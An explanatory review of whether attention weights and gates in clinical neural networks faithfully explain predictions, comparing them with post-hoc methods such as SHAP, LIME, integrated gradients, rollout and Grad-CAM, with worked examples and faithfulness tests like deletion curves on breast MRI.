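# Attention Weights and Gates as Explanations of Clinical Neural Networks, Compared with Post-hoc Methods

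## What are attention weights, gates and post-hoc explanations?

Attention weights and gates are numbers that a neural network computes for each input and uses to scale how much each part of the input enters the prediction. An attention weight scales one item in a set, such as a word in a clinical note, a hospital visit or a patch of a tissue slide. A gate scales a feature or a whole source of data, such as all of a patient's laboratory results. These numbers are easy to extract and draw as a heat map, and many medical papers present them as the explanation of a prediction. The main alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes after training. Researchers disagree about how well either kind of explanation shows what drove a prediction.

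For example, in *Hierarchical embedding attention for overall survival prediction in lung cancer*, Paolo, Greco and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict survival from the free-text reports of 231 Italian patients. For one patient, the network put the risk of death within 29 months at 86%. The paper attributes this score mainly to the patient's other illnesses (a leaking aortic valve and a heart attack) and to certain drugs, because the sentences mentioning them had high attention weights, 0.081 and 0.069. These weights show only that the sentences counted for more than others in an average over all the sentences, and together they make up about 15% of the total. Sentences giving the patient's height and body weight also ranked high. A clinician who sees the sentences about illnesses and drugs in red will probably conclude that heart disease is the reason for the score, which may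 be true, but the weights don't establish it.

### Attention pooling

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) introduced weights of this kind for translation in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Earlier networks encoded a whole source sentence as one vector of fixed length and did badly on long sentences. Their network instead computed a new weighted sum of the source words for every word of the translation. They already described a weight as reflecting the "importance" of a source word. A clinical classifier usually needs only one such sum, because it makes one prediction from the whole note or record.

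The calculation has four steps, which Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, write out for text. First, an encoder turns each item i into a vector hᵢ. In most text models this vector also carries information about the surrounding words. Second, a small scoring network gives each vector a single number, for example

eᵢ = vᵀ tanh(W₁hᵢ + W₂q)

where v, W₁ and W₂ are learned and q is a query, such as the vector of a question about the text. Models with no question to answer can leave q out. Third, the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

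aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

The weights are all positive and sum to 1. Fourth, the network adds up the vectors in proportion to their weights and passes the result to an output layer:

h = Σ aᵢhᵢ, ŷ = σ(θ·h)

Here θ is another set of learned parameters and σ is a function, often the sigmoid, that converts the result into a probability ŷ.

Three sentences with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If all three scores rise by 5, the weights stay the same, because each weight is a share relative to the other items in the same input. Training adjusts the scoring parameters together with all the others, only to reduce the error of the final prediction, without labels showing which sentences should get large weights.

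The same scheme is common in pathology, where a slide is too large to process as one image and usually has a single label, such as benign or malignant. Learning from a label for the whole set, without labels for the patches, is called multiple-instance learning. In *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018) cut each image into patches, computed a weight for every patch and classified the weighted sum. They proposed using the weights to point a doctor to regions of interest. Ideally the high weights would fall on the malignant patches, but they described the weights as a proxy for patch-level scores. They also tried a "gated attention" variant, which multiplies the tanh term inside the score by a sigmoid term. Despite its name, this variant still produces ordinary attention weights that sum to 1.

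### Gates over features and data sources

A sigmoid gate squeezes a score into the range from 0 to 1 and multiplies something by the result. Arevalo, Montes-y-Gómez and colleagues (2017), in *Gated Multimodal Units for Information Fusion*, used one to combine two modalities, or kinds of data. Their task was to predict a film's genre from its poster and its plot summary. With xᵥ for the image features and xₜ for the text features, the unit computes

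hᵥ = tanh(Wᵥxᵥ), hₜ = tanh(Wₜxₜ)

z = σ(W[xᵥ, xₜ])

h = z·hᵥ + (1 − z)·hₜ

The gate gives nearly all the weight to the poster when z is near 1 and to the plot when z is near 0. It computes z from both modalities, so the poster's weight also depends on the plot.

For more than two modalities, Arevalo and colleagues give each its own gate. *Towards Intelligent Speech Assistants in Operating Rooms* (2024) applies this form to three microphone channels recorded during surgery. Each channel k has a gate zₖ between 0 and 1, and the output is Σ zₖhₖ. These gates are independent, so all can be nearly open or nearly closed at once. A softmax gate instead computes one score per modality and applies the softmax, so the modalities' weights sum to 1, as the words' weights do in attention pooling. With two modalities the designs coincide, since a softmax over scores s₁ and s₂ gives the first modality a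 weight of σ(s₁ − s₂) and the second the remainder.

Authors use these terms loosely. *MorphoNet*, a 2026 network for classifying skin lesions, has an "attention mechanism" that passes 23 features of a lesion through a sigmoid, divides the results by their sum and multiplies each feature by its rescaled result. In this report, those rescaled results are gates because the network never adds the features together, even though raising one result lowers the others.

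Weights and gates are called built-in, or intrinsic, explanations because the network computes them and uses them to produce its output. Reading them takes no extra computation. By contrast, a hospital could skip a post-hoc calculation without changing any prediction. Papers disagree about this classification. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) lists attention as intrinsic, whereas *Interpretable clinical prediction via attention-based neural network* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) lists it among the post-hoc techniques. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2025) rejects a hard division and places all models on a continuum of explainability.

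### Post-hoc explanations

Post-hoc methods are applied to a model after it has been trained. Most produce an attribution, a score for how much each input contributed to one prediction, and they differ mainly in how they probe the model.

An input gradient is the derivative of the output with respect to one input, ∂ŷ/∂xᵢ. It measures how fast the risk score would move if that input changed very slightly, and so describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the patient's actual values. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), collect gradients along a straight path from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to the real input x:

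IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For a differentiable model, the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the two outputs (*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, 2018). In practice, programs approximate the integral with a finite number of steps. *Multimodal Prediction of Renal Tumor Malignancy*, a 2026 study, used 50 steps to rank the words of radiology reports. Sundararajan and colleagues noted that their method does not address interactions between inputs.

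*Grad-CAM* (2016) explains convolutional networks, which pass small filters across an image. It takes the gradients of a class score, such as the score for "pneumonia", at the last convolutional layer and turns them into a map of the regions important for that class. The map is coarse because that layer has far fewer positions than the image has pixels.

Occlusion removes or covers one input, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. Jain and Wallace use a text version called leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time. This method doesn't require gradients, but it requires one run per word, and the hospital discharge summaries in their data average about 2,000 words.

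LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes altered copies of the input, collects the model's output for each copy and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) describes LIME as a local approximation of the model around a single prediction. LIME samples the copies at random, so two runs on the same patient can give different attributions. Wang and colleagues consider this inconsistency a reason against using LIME in high-stakes decisions.

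SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), introduced by Lundberg and Lee in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes the features as the players and the prediction as the payout. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that feature joins those already included, taken over all the orders in which the features could join. Suppose a model's average predicted risk is 10%. Knowing only a patient's age raises it to 20%, knowing only the creatinine level raises it to 30%, and knowing both raises it to 50%. Age adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 15. Creatinine adds 20 or 30, so its value is 25. The two values sum to 40 points, the difference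 between the average prediction and this patient's. LIME does not guarantee that its values sum to this difference. Computing exact Shapley values takes exponentially more work as the number of features grows, so practical programs approximate them. Wang and colleagues add that when two features carry much the same information, such as systolic and mean blood pressure, SHAP can split the credit between them arbitrarily.

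A Shapley value and an attention weight are therefore different kinds of quantity, even when both appear as the same red shading. The Shapley value is in the units of the prediction and can be negative. The attention weight is a share of a sum inside the network and has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a sentence raised or lowered the risk.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that papers on explanation often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. To show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is correct and random punctuation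 marks when its answer is wrong. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task as a result, even though the highlights have no connection with how the system reached any answer. Similarly, a clinical network could convince a cardiologist by highlighting "myocardial infarction" in a note when the risk score actually came from the note's length.

Expert approval therefore cannot establish faithfulness. Paolo and colleagues showed four specialists the highlighted reports of four patients and measured 67.2% agreement with the importance that the weights implied. This agreement is evidence of plausibility, from a very small sample. The specialists wanted more emphasis on the diagnosis, but nearly all the patients had the same diagnosis, so it could do little to tell them apart. A low weight on the diagnosis may look wrong to a doctor and still be faithful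 to the model. Paolo and colleagues came closer to testing faithfulness when they retrained the network on randomly shuffled survival labels. The new attention maps had a mean cosine similarity of 0.578 to the original ones (1 would mean identical proportions), which they interpreted as a substantial difference. This indicates that the maps depend on what the network learned, but it does not show that the sentences in red produced the 86%.

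Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to built-in explanations as to post-hoc ones, and treat "inherent interpretability" as a claim that needs verification. They also think that perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach for any method, and propose judging faithfulness by degree, since an explanation may be faithful enough for one task or group of inputs but not for another. Rizzo and colleagues bring the distinction into biomedicine by dividing an explanation into evidence, meaning any information that comes from the model, and a person's interpretation of it. In the lung cancer case, the evidence is the weight of 0.081, which is exact. The interpretation is that heart disease accounts for the score, and only this part can be unfaithful.

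### Weights as importance in the medical literature

Medical papers have interpreted weights as reasons for years. Chen and colleagues predicted readmission for 736 heart failure patients from 105 features, multiplied each feature by a softmax weight, and called the weight the feature's "contribution". The highest weights mostly went to NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, and they took the match with clinical practice as support. Papers still interpret weights this way. *MorphoNet* treats features with values near 1 as important and those with values near 0 as irrelevant. *Efficient deep neural networks for cancer detection on histopathology*, from October 2025, describes attention scores as proportional to the relevance of a slide's patches. A January 2026 paper on brain scans, *Multimodal Fusion and Transfer Learning for the Detection of Degenerative Parkinsonisms*, reports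 the share of attention going to the image and to the numerical data under the heading "Explainability". A review, *A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence for Brain Tumor Analysis* (May 2026), recommends attention-based fusion partly because it yields a signal of which modality drove the prediction "as a by-product".

Other recent authors warn against this reading. Wang and colleagues write that attention weights "are not feature importance scores" and call the confusion common in clinical AI. *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a September 2026 review, cautions that attention maps should not by themselves count as causal or clinically valid explanations. Zhao, Hu and Fang (2026) include a similar caveat in *Multimodal spatiotemporal graph convolutional attention network for dynamic risk stratification*, which presents their own model for combining several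 kinds of patient data with learned weights.

The warnings go back to a 2019 dispute among natural language processing researchers. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often correlated poorly with gradients and that very different weights could give nearly the same prediction. In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that this experiment had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them. Serrano and Smith took a middle position in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), concluding that weights are a noisy guide to importance.

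Having separated weights from importance, Wang and colleagues still credit attention with "genuine interpretability" for signals over time. Their main example, a model of anaesthetic depth whose weights agree with known brain physiology, supports this only by plausibility. A direct comparison can give a quite different result. *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules*, an October 2026 study of gene activity in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, compared the ranking of genes by attention with rankings by how much the prediction depended on each gene. The correlations were negative, as strong as −0.57, so a gene list based on the attention weights would have been misleading. The paper suggests that the weights may have followed some dominant technical variation in the blood samples. The cohort was small,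 and the result concerns one type of network.

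## Why can an input with a large weight have a small effect?

In attention pooling, the output layer receives only the weighted sum of the vectors, so a large weight on a vector that this layer hardly responds to has hardly any effect on the prediction. With a linear output layer, the calculation splits neatly by entry. The number that enters the final sigmoid, called the logit, is

L = θ·h = Σ aᵢ(θ·hᵢ) = Σ aᵢsᵢ

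Here sᵢ = θ·hᵢ is the output score of entry i, the logit the network would produce if that entry had all the weight. A logit of 0 corresponds to a risk of 50%, and a higher logit means a higher risk.

### A worked example

Suppose a patient's record has three entries: a routine check-up, a hospital admission for heart failure and a normal heart scan. Their weights and output scores give a logit of 0.57, or a risk of 64%.

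| Entry | Weight | Output score | Contribution (weight × score) | Logit without the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine check-up | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.67 |
| Heart failure admission | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.60 | −0.04 |
| Normal heart scan | 0.10 | −1.0 | −0.10 | 0.74 |

A heat map of the weights would show the check-up in the darkest red, but the admission contributes more than eight times as much to the logit.

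The last column removes one entry at a time and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, as the softmax would. Without the check-up, the admission's weight rises from 0.20 to 0.67 and the scan's from 0.10 to 0.33. The logit becomes 2.00 − 0.33 = 1.67, a risk of 84%. Deleting the check-up thus raises the risk, even though its contribution was positive. This happens because the logit is a weighted average of the output scores, and the check-up's score of 0.1 is below the average of 0.57. While the check-up is in the record, it takes up weight that would otherwise go mostly to the admission. In general, deleting entry i changes the logit by

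aᵢ(L − sᵢ)/(1 − aᵢ)

so the direction of the change depends on whether the entry's score is above or below the current logit, and not on whether the score is positive.

Which entry is most important depends on the question. The admission matters most if a clinician wants to know how much of the logit came through each entry. The check-up matters most if the question is what the model would have predicted had an entry never been recorded, since deleting the check-up moves the logit by 1.10 and deleting the admission moves it by only 0.61. The weight itself measures how far the logit would move if an entry's output score rose by one unit and the weights stayed fixed. If an empty record has a logit of 0, the Shapley values are −0.55 for the check-up, 1.75 for the admission and −0.64 for the scan, so the check-up counts as lowering the risk.

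Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, similarly distinguish sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when an input changes, from saliency, which is the effect of the actual input. Rizzo and colleagues require any interpretation of a weight to be a testable hypothesis with clearly defined variables. The claim "this entry was important" meets that requirement only once someone specifies what would change and what stays fixed.

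### Comparison with gradients and LIME

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out how these quantities are related in a text classifier with a single attention layer. For one set of weights, and in the notation used here, the gradient of the logit with respect to the input vector xᵢ of word i is exactly

∂L/∂xᵢ = aᵢ[u + (sᵢ − L)k]

The vector u is the direction in which changing the word would raise its output score, and k is the direction in which changing it would raise its attention weight. The factor sᵢ − L compares the word's score with the average, and this comparison also determines the effect of deleting the word. Moving weight to a word raises the logit only if the word's score is above the average. For the check-up, this factor is −0.47. Because aᵢ multiplies the whole bracket, gradients partly depend on the weights, which may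 explain why the two sometimes correlate. Lopardo and colleagues warn that this may not be true of deeper models.

Lopardo and colleagues derived an approximation of LIME's coefficients for long texts. A word's coefficient is about 3/2 times the difference between the word's contribution aᵢsᵢ and that of the placeholder that replaces it, so LIME estimates something close to the contribution column of the table. If a word's output score is 0, its attention weight does not affect the coefficient, however large the weight is. They consider this an advantage, because the output layer has cancelled the word's effect and a heat map of the weights would still highlight the word. Their formula matched LIME's actual output well on a review of 99 tokens. They conclude that post-hoc methods give more useful insights than raw weights, but their mathematics covers only one layer, without the further non-linear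 steps of a practical transformer.

### Scale

A gate's effect depends on the weight that follows it. A gate of 0.9 followed by a weight of 1 multiplies a feature by 0.9, and so does a gate of 0.1 followed by a weight of 9. The two networks make the same predictions, although the first gate looks open and the second nearly closed. The gate's value is therefore non-identifiable, meaning that no amount of training data can determine it.

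Liu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming*, shrank image networks by deleting the channels with the smallest learned scaling factors. They noted that these factors are not a meaningful measure of importance in a network without normalisation, because the network can shrink a factor and enlarge the neighbouring weights to compensate. They therefore used the factors inside batch normalisation, which first brings every channel to a common mean and spread, and added a penalty that pushed the factors towards zero. With these precautions, they could remove 70% of one network's channels and, after further training, get a test error of 6.20%, compared with 6.34% before, though the further training may have repaired some of the damage. Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference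 for EEG*, found that their gates correlated negatively with the effect of removing each feature and retraining. They give the same freedom to rescale as a reason for caution about gates.

Downstream weights can offset the scale of the gates, which is mainly a problem when comparing different features. For a single feature such as creatinine, the same downstream weight applies to every patient, so if the gate is 0.9 for one patient and 0.1 for another, the same creatinine level counts nine times as much for the first. Even this comparison fails when an encoder produces the feature, as it does for an image or a note, because the encoder's output can also vary in size between patients and offset the gate.

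A softmax removes only part of this freedom. It makes the weights sum to 1, so the network can't halve them all and double everything downstream, but it doesn't fix the length of the vectors they multiply. The check-up's contribution of 0.07 could equally come from a weight of 0.07 and an output score of 1.0, with the remaining 0.63 going to an entry whose score is 0. The fixed total also makes weights hard to compare between patients, since the average weight is 0.33 in a record of three entries and 0.0005 in a note of 2,000 words.

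In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found this kind of compensation in the language model BERT. Earlier work had shown that BERT gives large weights to separators, markers that only divide one passage from the next, and that changing these weights hardly alters its predictions. In 992 Wikipedia extracts, the separators' weights and vector lengths had a rank correlation of −0.69, so large weights tended to fall on short vectors and the products were small. This supports an earlier suggestion that separators receive weight when nothing in the text is relevant, because the softmax weights must sum to 1. The check-up in the example could have received its weight of 0.70 for the same reason. Kobayashi and colleagues propose using the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight. This corrects for scale, but a long vector can still have an output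 score of 0 if it points in a direction that the output layer doesn't use.

### Sign, context and redundancy

Attention weights have no sign, so a heat map of them can't show that the normal scan lowers the risk. Lopardo and colleagues examined a sentiment classifier whose attention weights ranked "popular" as the most important word of a review. None of the post-hoc methods they tried ranked it first. Of those methods, only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the input marked any word as counting against the prediction.

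Each weight also applies to a hidden vector, which can contain information from words or visits other than the one printed beside it. In the phrase "no evidence of heart failure", an encoder that reads the surrounding text will probably give "failure" a vector that includes the negation. A large weight on "failure" may then reflect the word "no", which has a small weight of its own. In principle, an encoder could gather the meaning of a whole note in the vector of its last full stop. One of Bastings and Filippova's main objections to attention as an explanation is that the weights describe one point in the computation, whereas most saliency methods cover the whole path from the input words to the output. The formula above for deleting an entry also assumes that the other entries' vectors stay the same, but deleting "no" would change the vector of "failure".

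Mixing can also make hidden vectors similar to one another. Bastings and Filippova cite work by Mohankumar and colleagues that found high similarity among the hidden states of recurrent text models. If all the vectors were identical, their weighted average would be the same whatever the weights, so the differences shown in a heat map would have no effect on the prediction.

An input with a large weight can also have a small effect because medical records repeat information. Suppose a record has only two entries, both describing the same heart failure admission, each with an output score of 2.0 and a weight of 0.5. The logit is 2.0, and it stays the same if either entry is removed, because the other then receives all the weight. Each entry contributes half of the logit, but neither is necessary. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give the same logit, so two training runs could rank the entries in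 opposite orders with the same accuracy. This redundancy affects post-hoc methods too, since deleting one entry at a time would give both a score of 0.

### Predictions encoded in masks

Some models use a hard selection instead of a soft weight. One network, the selector, looks at the whole input and chooses a few features. A second network, the predictor, makes the prediction from those features. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that when the two networks train together, the chosen features may not be the reason for the output at all, even though the predictor receives nothing else.

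Jethani and colleagues applied L2X, a method in which a selector chooses the inputs that a predictor sees, to images of handwritten digits and let the selector keep only one of 784 pixels. The predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits. A single pixel's value can't distinguish ten digits, but the selector has seen the whole image, so training can lead it to encode the digit in the pixel's position, with one position for every 3 and another for every 7. The predictor then only has to map positions to digits. In a hospital, the equivalent would be a model that highlights the first word of a discharge summary for low-risk patients and the last word for high-risk ones. They also proved that, when the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a penalty on the number of selected features never selects more than one feature.

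EVAL-X, a separate evaluator trained on images with randomly chosen pixels missing, can detect the problem. Random masks carry no information about the digit, so EVAL-X could learn only from the visible pixels. Its accuracy on L2X's selections was 11.4%, about what guessing would give. The result was similar on 5,600 chest X-rays, half of them showing an enlarged heart. A model trained on whole images was 78.0% accurate, and L2X was 75.0% accurate using a few selected squares. EVAL-X was only 54.0% accurate on the same squares.

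Joint training can also hide an input that matters. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, imaging of the heart best predicts death, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector can use troponin to choose between the two images and then leave it out, because the predictor can infer from the chosen image whether troponin was abnormal. Troponin would then affect every prediction without appearing in any explanation. In simulated data with a variable of this kind, L2X selected it in between 24% and 62% of cases. REAL-X, the method Jethani and colleagues propose, selected it every time. It trains the predictor on random masks, so the predictor can't learn to extract information from the selector's choice of inputs.

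Attention weights and gates are softer than these masks, but they too are usually trained jointly with the rest of the network. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (2020) identifies "combinatorial shortcuts" as a root cause of uninterpretable attention. In a combinatorial shortcut, the pattern of weights itself carries information to later layers. In plain attention pooling, the output layer receives only the weighted sum, not the weights, so a shortcut would have to pass through the vectors. For instance, the encoder could store its prediction for the whole note in the vector of a comma, and the comma could then get the largest weight.

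### Transformers with many layers and heads

A transformer has many sets of attention weights. In each layer, every token (a word, part of a word or image patch) gets a new vector, a weighted sum over all the tokens. Several heads do this in parallel with different weights, and a residual connection adds the token's old vector to the result. The standard BERT model has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 tables of weights for one input. The output layer usually makes the prediction from the final vector of an extra classification token. Many papers display that token's weights in the last layer, where each token's vector already contains a mixture of the others.

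Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, traces this mixing back to the input. For each layer l it averages the weights over the heads into one matrix Aₗ and gives half of the total to the residual connection:

Âₗ = 0.5Aₗ + 0.5I

Here I is the identity matrix, which represents each token keeping its own vector. The method then multiplies the matrices of all the layers, ÂL⋯Â₂Â₁, and takes the row for the classification token. As *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains, this is the same as multiplying the weights along each path from an input token to the output and adding up the products.

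For example, suppose a model has two layers and reads two words, x and y. In the second layer, the classification token gives x a weight of 1 and y a weight of 0. In the first layer, x takes 0.8 of its weighted sum from y and 0.2 from itself, while the classification token attends only to itself. Rollout gives 0.3 to x, 0.2 to y and 0.5 to the classification token, so it includes y's contribution, which the second layer's weights leave out.

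Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word with a placeholder and measured the change in the predicted probability. These changes had a mean rank correlation of 0.29 with the last layer's raw weights and 0.71 with rollout. The improvement was much smaller in a sentiment model, where the correlation with gradients rose from 0.09 to 0.13. Rollout corrects for mixing across layers and for residual connections, but it still treats attention weights as proportions of information and doesn't account for vector lengths or the output layer. It also assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection. Rollout is a post-hoc calculation, although papers may label the resulting map simply "attention".

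In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) add that rollout produces the same map for every class. On a chest X-ray that shows both pneumonia and a fracture, the map for "pneumonia" would be identical to the map for "fracture". Rollout also can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Their alternative uses gradients to weight the attention. In the simpler version that Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) published in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, each layer's matrix is

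Ā = mean over heads of max(0, A × ∂y꜀/∂A)

where y꜀ is the score of the chosen class and the multiplication is entry by entry. A running relevance matrix R starts as the identity and, at each layer, becomes R + ĀR.

For the three-entry record, this rule gives values close to the contribution column. The derivative of the logit with respect to a weight, with the other weights fixed, is the entry's output score, so multiplying each weight by its derivative gives 0.07, 0.60 and −0.10. The admission now ranks first. Unlike raw weights and rollout, the gradient accounts for the vectors, the output layer and the choice of class. It also reduces the influence of heads that later layers barely use. But the rule sets negative products to 0, so the normal heart scan, which lowered the risk, looks the same as an entry with no effect. The 2021 version also covers models that combine text with images,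 by keeping separate relevance matrices within and between the two modalities.

Chefer and colleagues tested the 2020 version on 50,000 everyday photographs. This version replaces A in the product with a relevance score passed back from the output. They masked each image's pixels from most to least relevant and measured how fast a vision transformer lost accuracy. The area under the accuracy curve, which should be small if the map has found the pixels the model relies on, was 24.0% for raw attention, 20.1% for rollout and 17.0% for their method.

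## How is the faithfulness of an explanation tested, and where do the tests fail?

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a large network, so researchers have to test attributions indirectly. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that anyone who knew what mattered to a model wouldn't need to estimate it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, notes that the indirect tests define faithfulness in several ways that aren't equivalent, so an explanation can pass one test and fail another. Some explanations also pass certain tests by construction. For example, integrated gradients add up to the difference between two outputs by definition, so they automatically pass a test of that property.

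### Agreement with another attribution method

Jain and Wallace ranked the words of a text by attention weight and again by a post-hoc attribution, then correlated the two rankings. The usual measure, Kendall's τ, is the number of word pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1.

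A high correlation between attention weights and another attribution supports the weights only if the other attribution is faithful, because two methods can agree and both be wrong. For example, integrated gradients with a black baseline and the gradient multiplied by the input both give every black pixel a score of 0. On a chest X-ray, both would give a completely black region no importance, even if the network used that darkness to detect a collapsed lung.

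Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared attention with five post-hoc methods on five text datasets. In DistilBERT, a small transformer, attention rollout's correlations with the post-hoc methods ranged from 0.05 to 0.27. But the post-hoc methods hardly agreed with one another either. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, yet their correlations were between 0.04 and 0.18. Grad-SHAP agreed much better with integrated gradients (0.39 to 0.55), which it uses in its calculation. Agreement between two methods may therefore show mainly that they calculate their explanations in similar ways.

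A low correlation is also hard to interpret, since most words matter little and how a method ranks them is largely noise. In one film review, nearly all the methods highlighted the same word, but their average correlation was 0.01. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using agreement to evaluate attention. They suggest having people check whether explanations match intuition, but this would test plausibility rather than faithfulness.

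### Deletion and insertion curves

A more direct test changes the input and measures the change in the output. *RISE* (2018) proposed two versions for images. Deletion removes the most important pixels first, as in the masking test by Chefer and colleagues, and records the predicted probability of the class after each step. Insertion starts from an empty image and restores pixels in the same order. If the pixels ranked as most important are the ones the model uses, the probability should fall quickly under deletion and rise quickly under insertion.

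The area under the curve summarises the result. Suppose a model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9. Deleting a quarter of the pixels at a time lowers the probability to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives an area of 0.25. With a worse map, it falls steadily through 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.1, and the area is 0.5. For text, the equivalent measures are comprehensiveness, the drop in the prediction after removing the top-ranked words, and sufficiency, the drop when only those words remain.

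These tests examine the trained model itself, but on inputs that may be unlike anything in its training data. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in everyday photographs with a constant colour, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on images with the same amount missing, accuracy was 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to classify the images, and the original network failed largely because the images were unfamiliar. A deletion curve can be steep for the same reason.

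*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem in its definition of faithfulness. Under this definition, an attribution is faithful only relative to a particular model, a family of interventions and a tolerance. Its scores must predict the effects of the interventions within that tolerance, and the interventions must be valid. Masking is valid only if the model's training included masked inputs, which excludes models trained only on complete scans or records.

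*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps do better on the deletion curve and spread-out maps on the insertion curve. It argues that deletion is preferable because its early steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts from a black one.

### A case study in breast MRI

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (September 2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much such choices matter for a medical model. Their case study used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, labelled as no lesion, benign or malignant. They trained a transformer on 792 scans and tested it on 116. The model encodes each slice of a scan and then combines the slices. Its accuracy was only 57%, but it separated malignant cases from the rest fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.81 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

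They compared seven kinds of saliency map: last-layer attention, rollout, Grad-CAM, its variant HiResCAM, and three methods that combine attention with gradients (Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR). To delete a patch, they replaced it with black, white or the lowest intensity in the scan. The black and white values lay outside the range of the real scans. They also tried attention masking, which leaves the pixels unchanged and blocks the patch inside the transformer's attention calculation. The table shows the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) for four of the methods, averaged over the three classes.

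| Order of deletion | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best map beat a random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the same two maps beat random by 0.176 and 0.095. Poolpol and colleagues think the fixed values made the scans so unnatural that the position of the patches hardly mattered. The choice of masking also changed which map ranked first, but this is weaker evidence because the confidence intervals of the top two overlap in every column.

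The rest of the protocol had less effect on the leading maps. Under attention masking, Grad-CAM did better on insertion (0.637 against 0.621, where higher is better), and Gradient Attention Rollout did better on the first 30% of deletions (0.110 against 0.117). The intervals for these scores also overlap.

A second problem is that a test that tracks the probability of one class favours Grad-CAM over last-layer attention and rollout, which don't depend on the class. Poolpol and colleagues made class-agnostic versions of the gradient methods by averaging their maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random, while last-layer attention scored 0.407 and rollout 0.413. They infer that part of class-specific methods' advantage comes from information about the class. However, the averaged versions also use absolute gradients instead of positive ones,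 which may have contributed to the rise in Grad-CAM's score.

They recommend using attention masking for transformers, comparing class-specific maps separately from class-agnostic ones, and testing maps quantitatively before anyone interprets them clinically. In their study, a map's appearance was a poor guide to its faithfulness. All the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion on a malignant scan, although the methods' scores differed widely. Attention masking is probably the best of the four options, but a network that has always received complete scans may still respond oddly when patches are missing, so masking doesn't guarantee a valid test.

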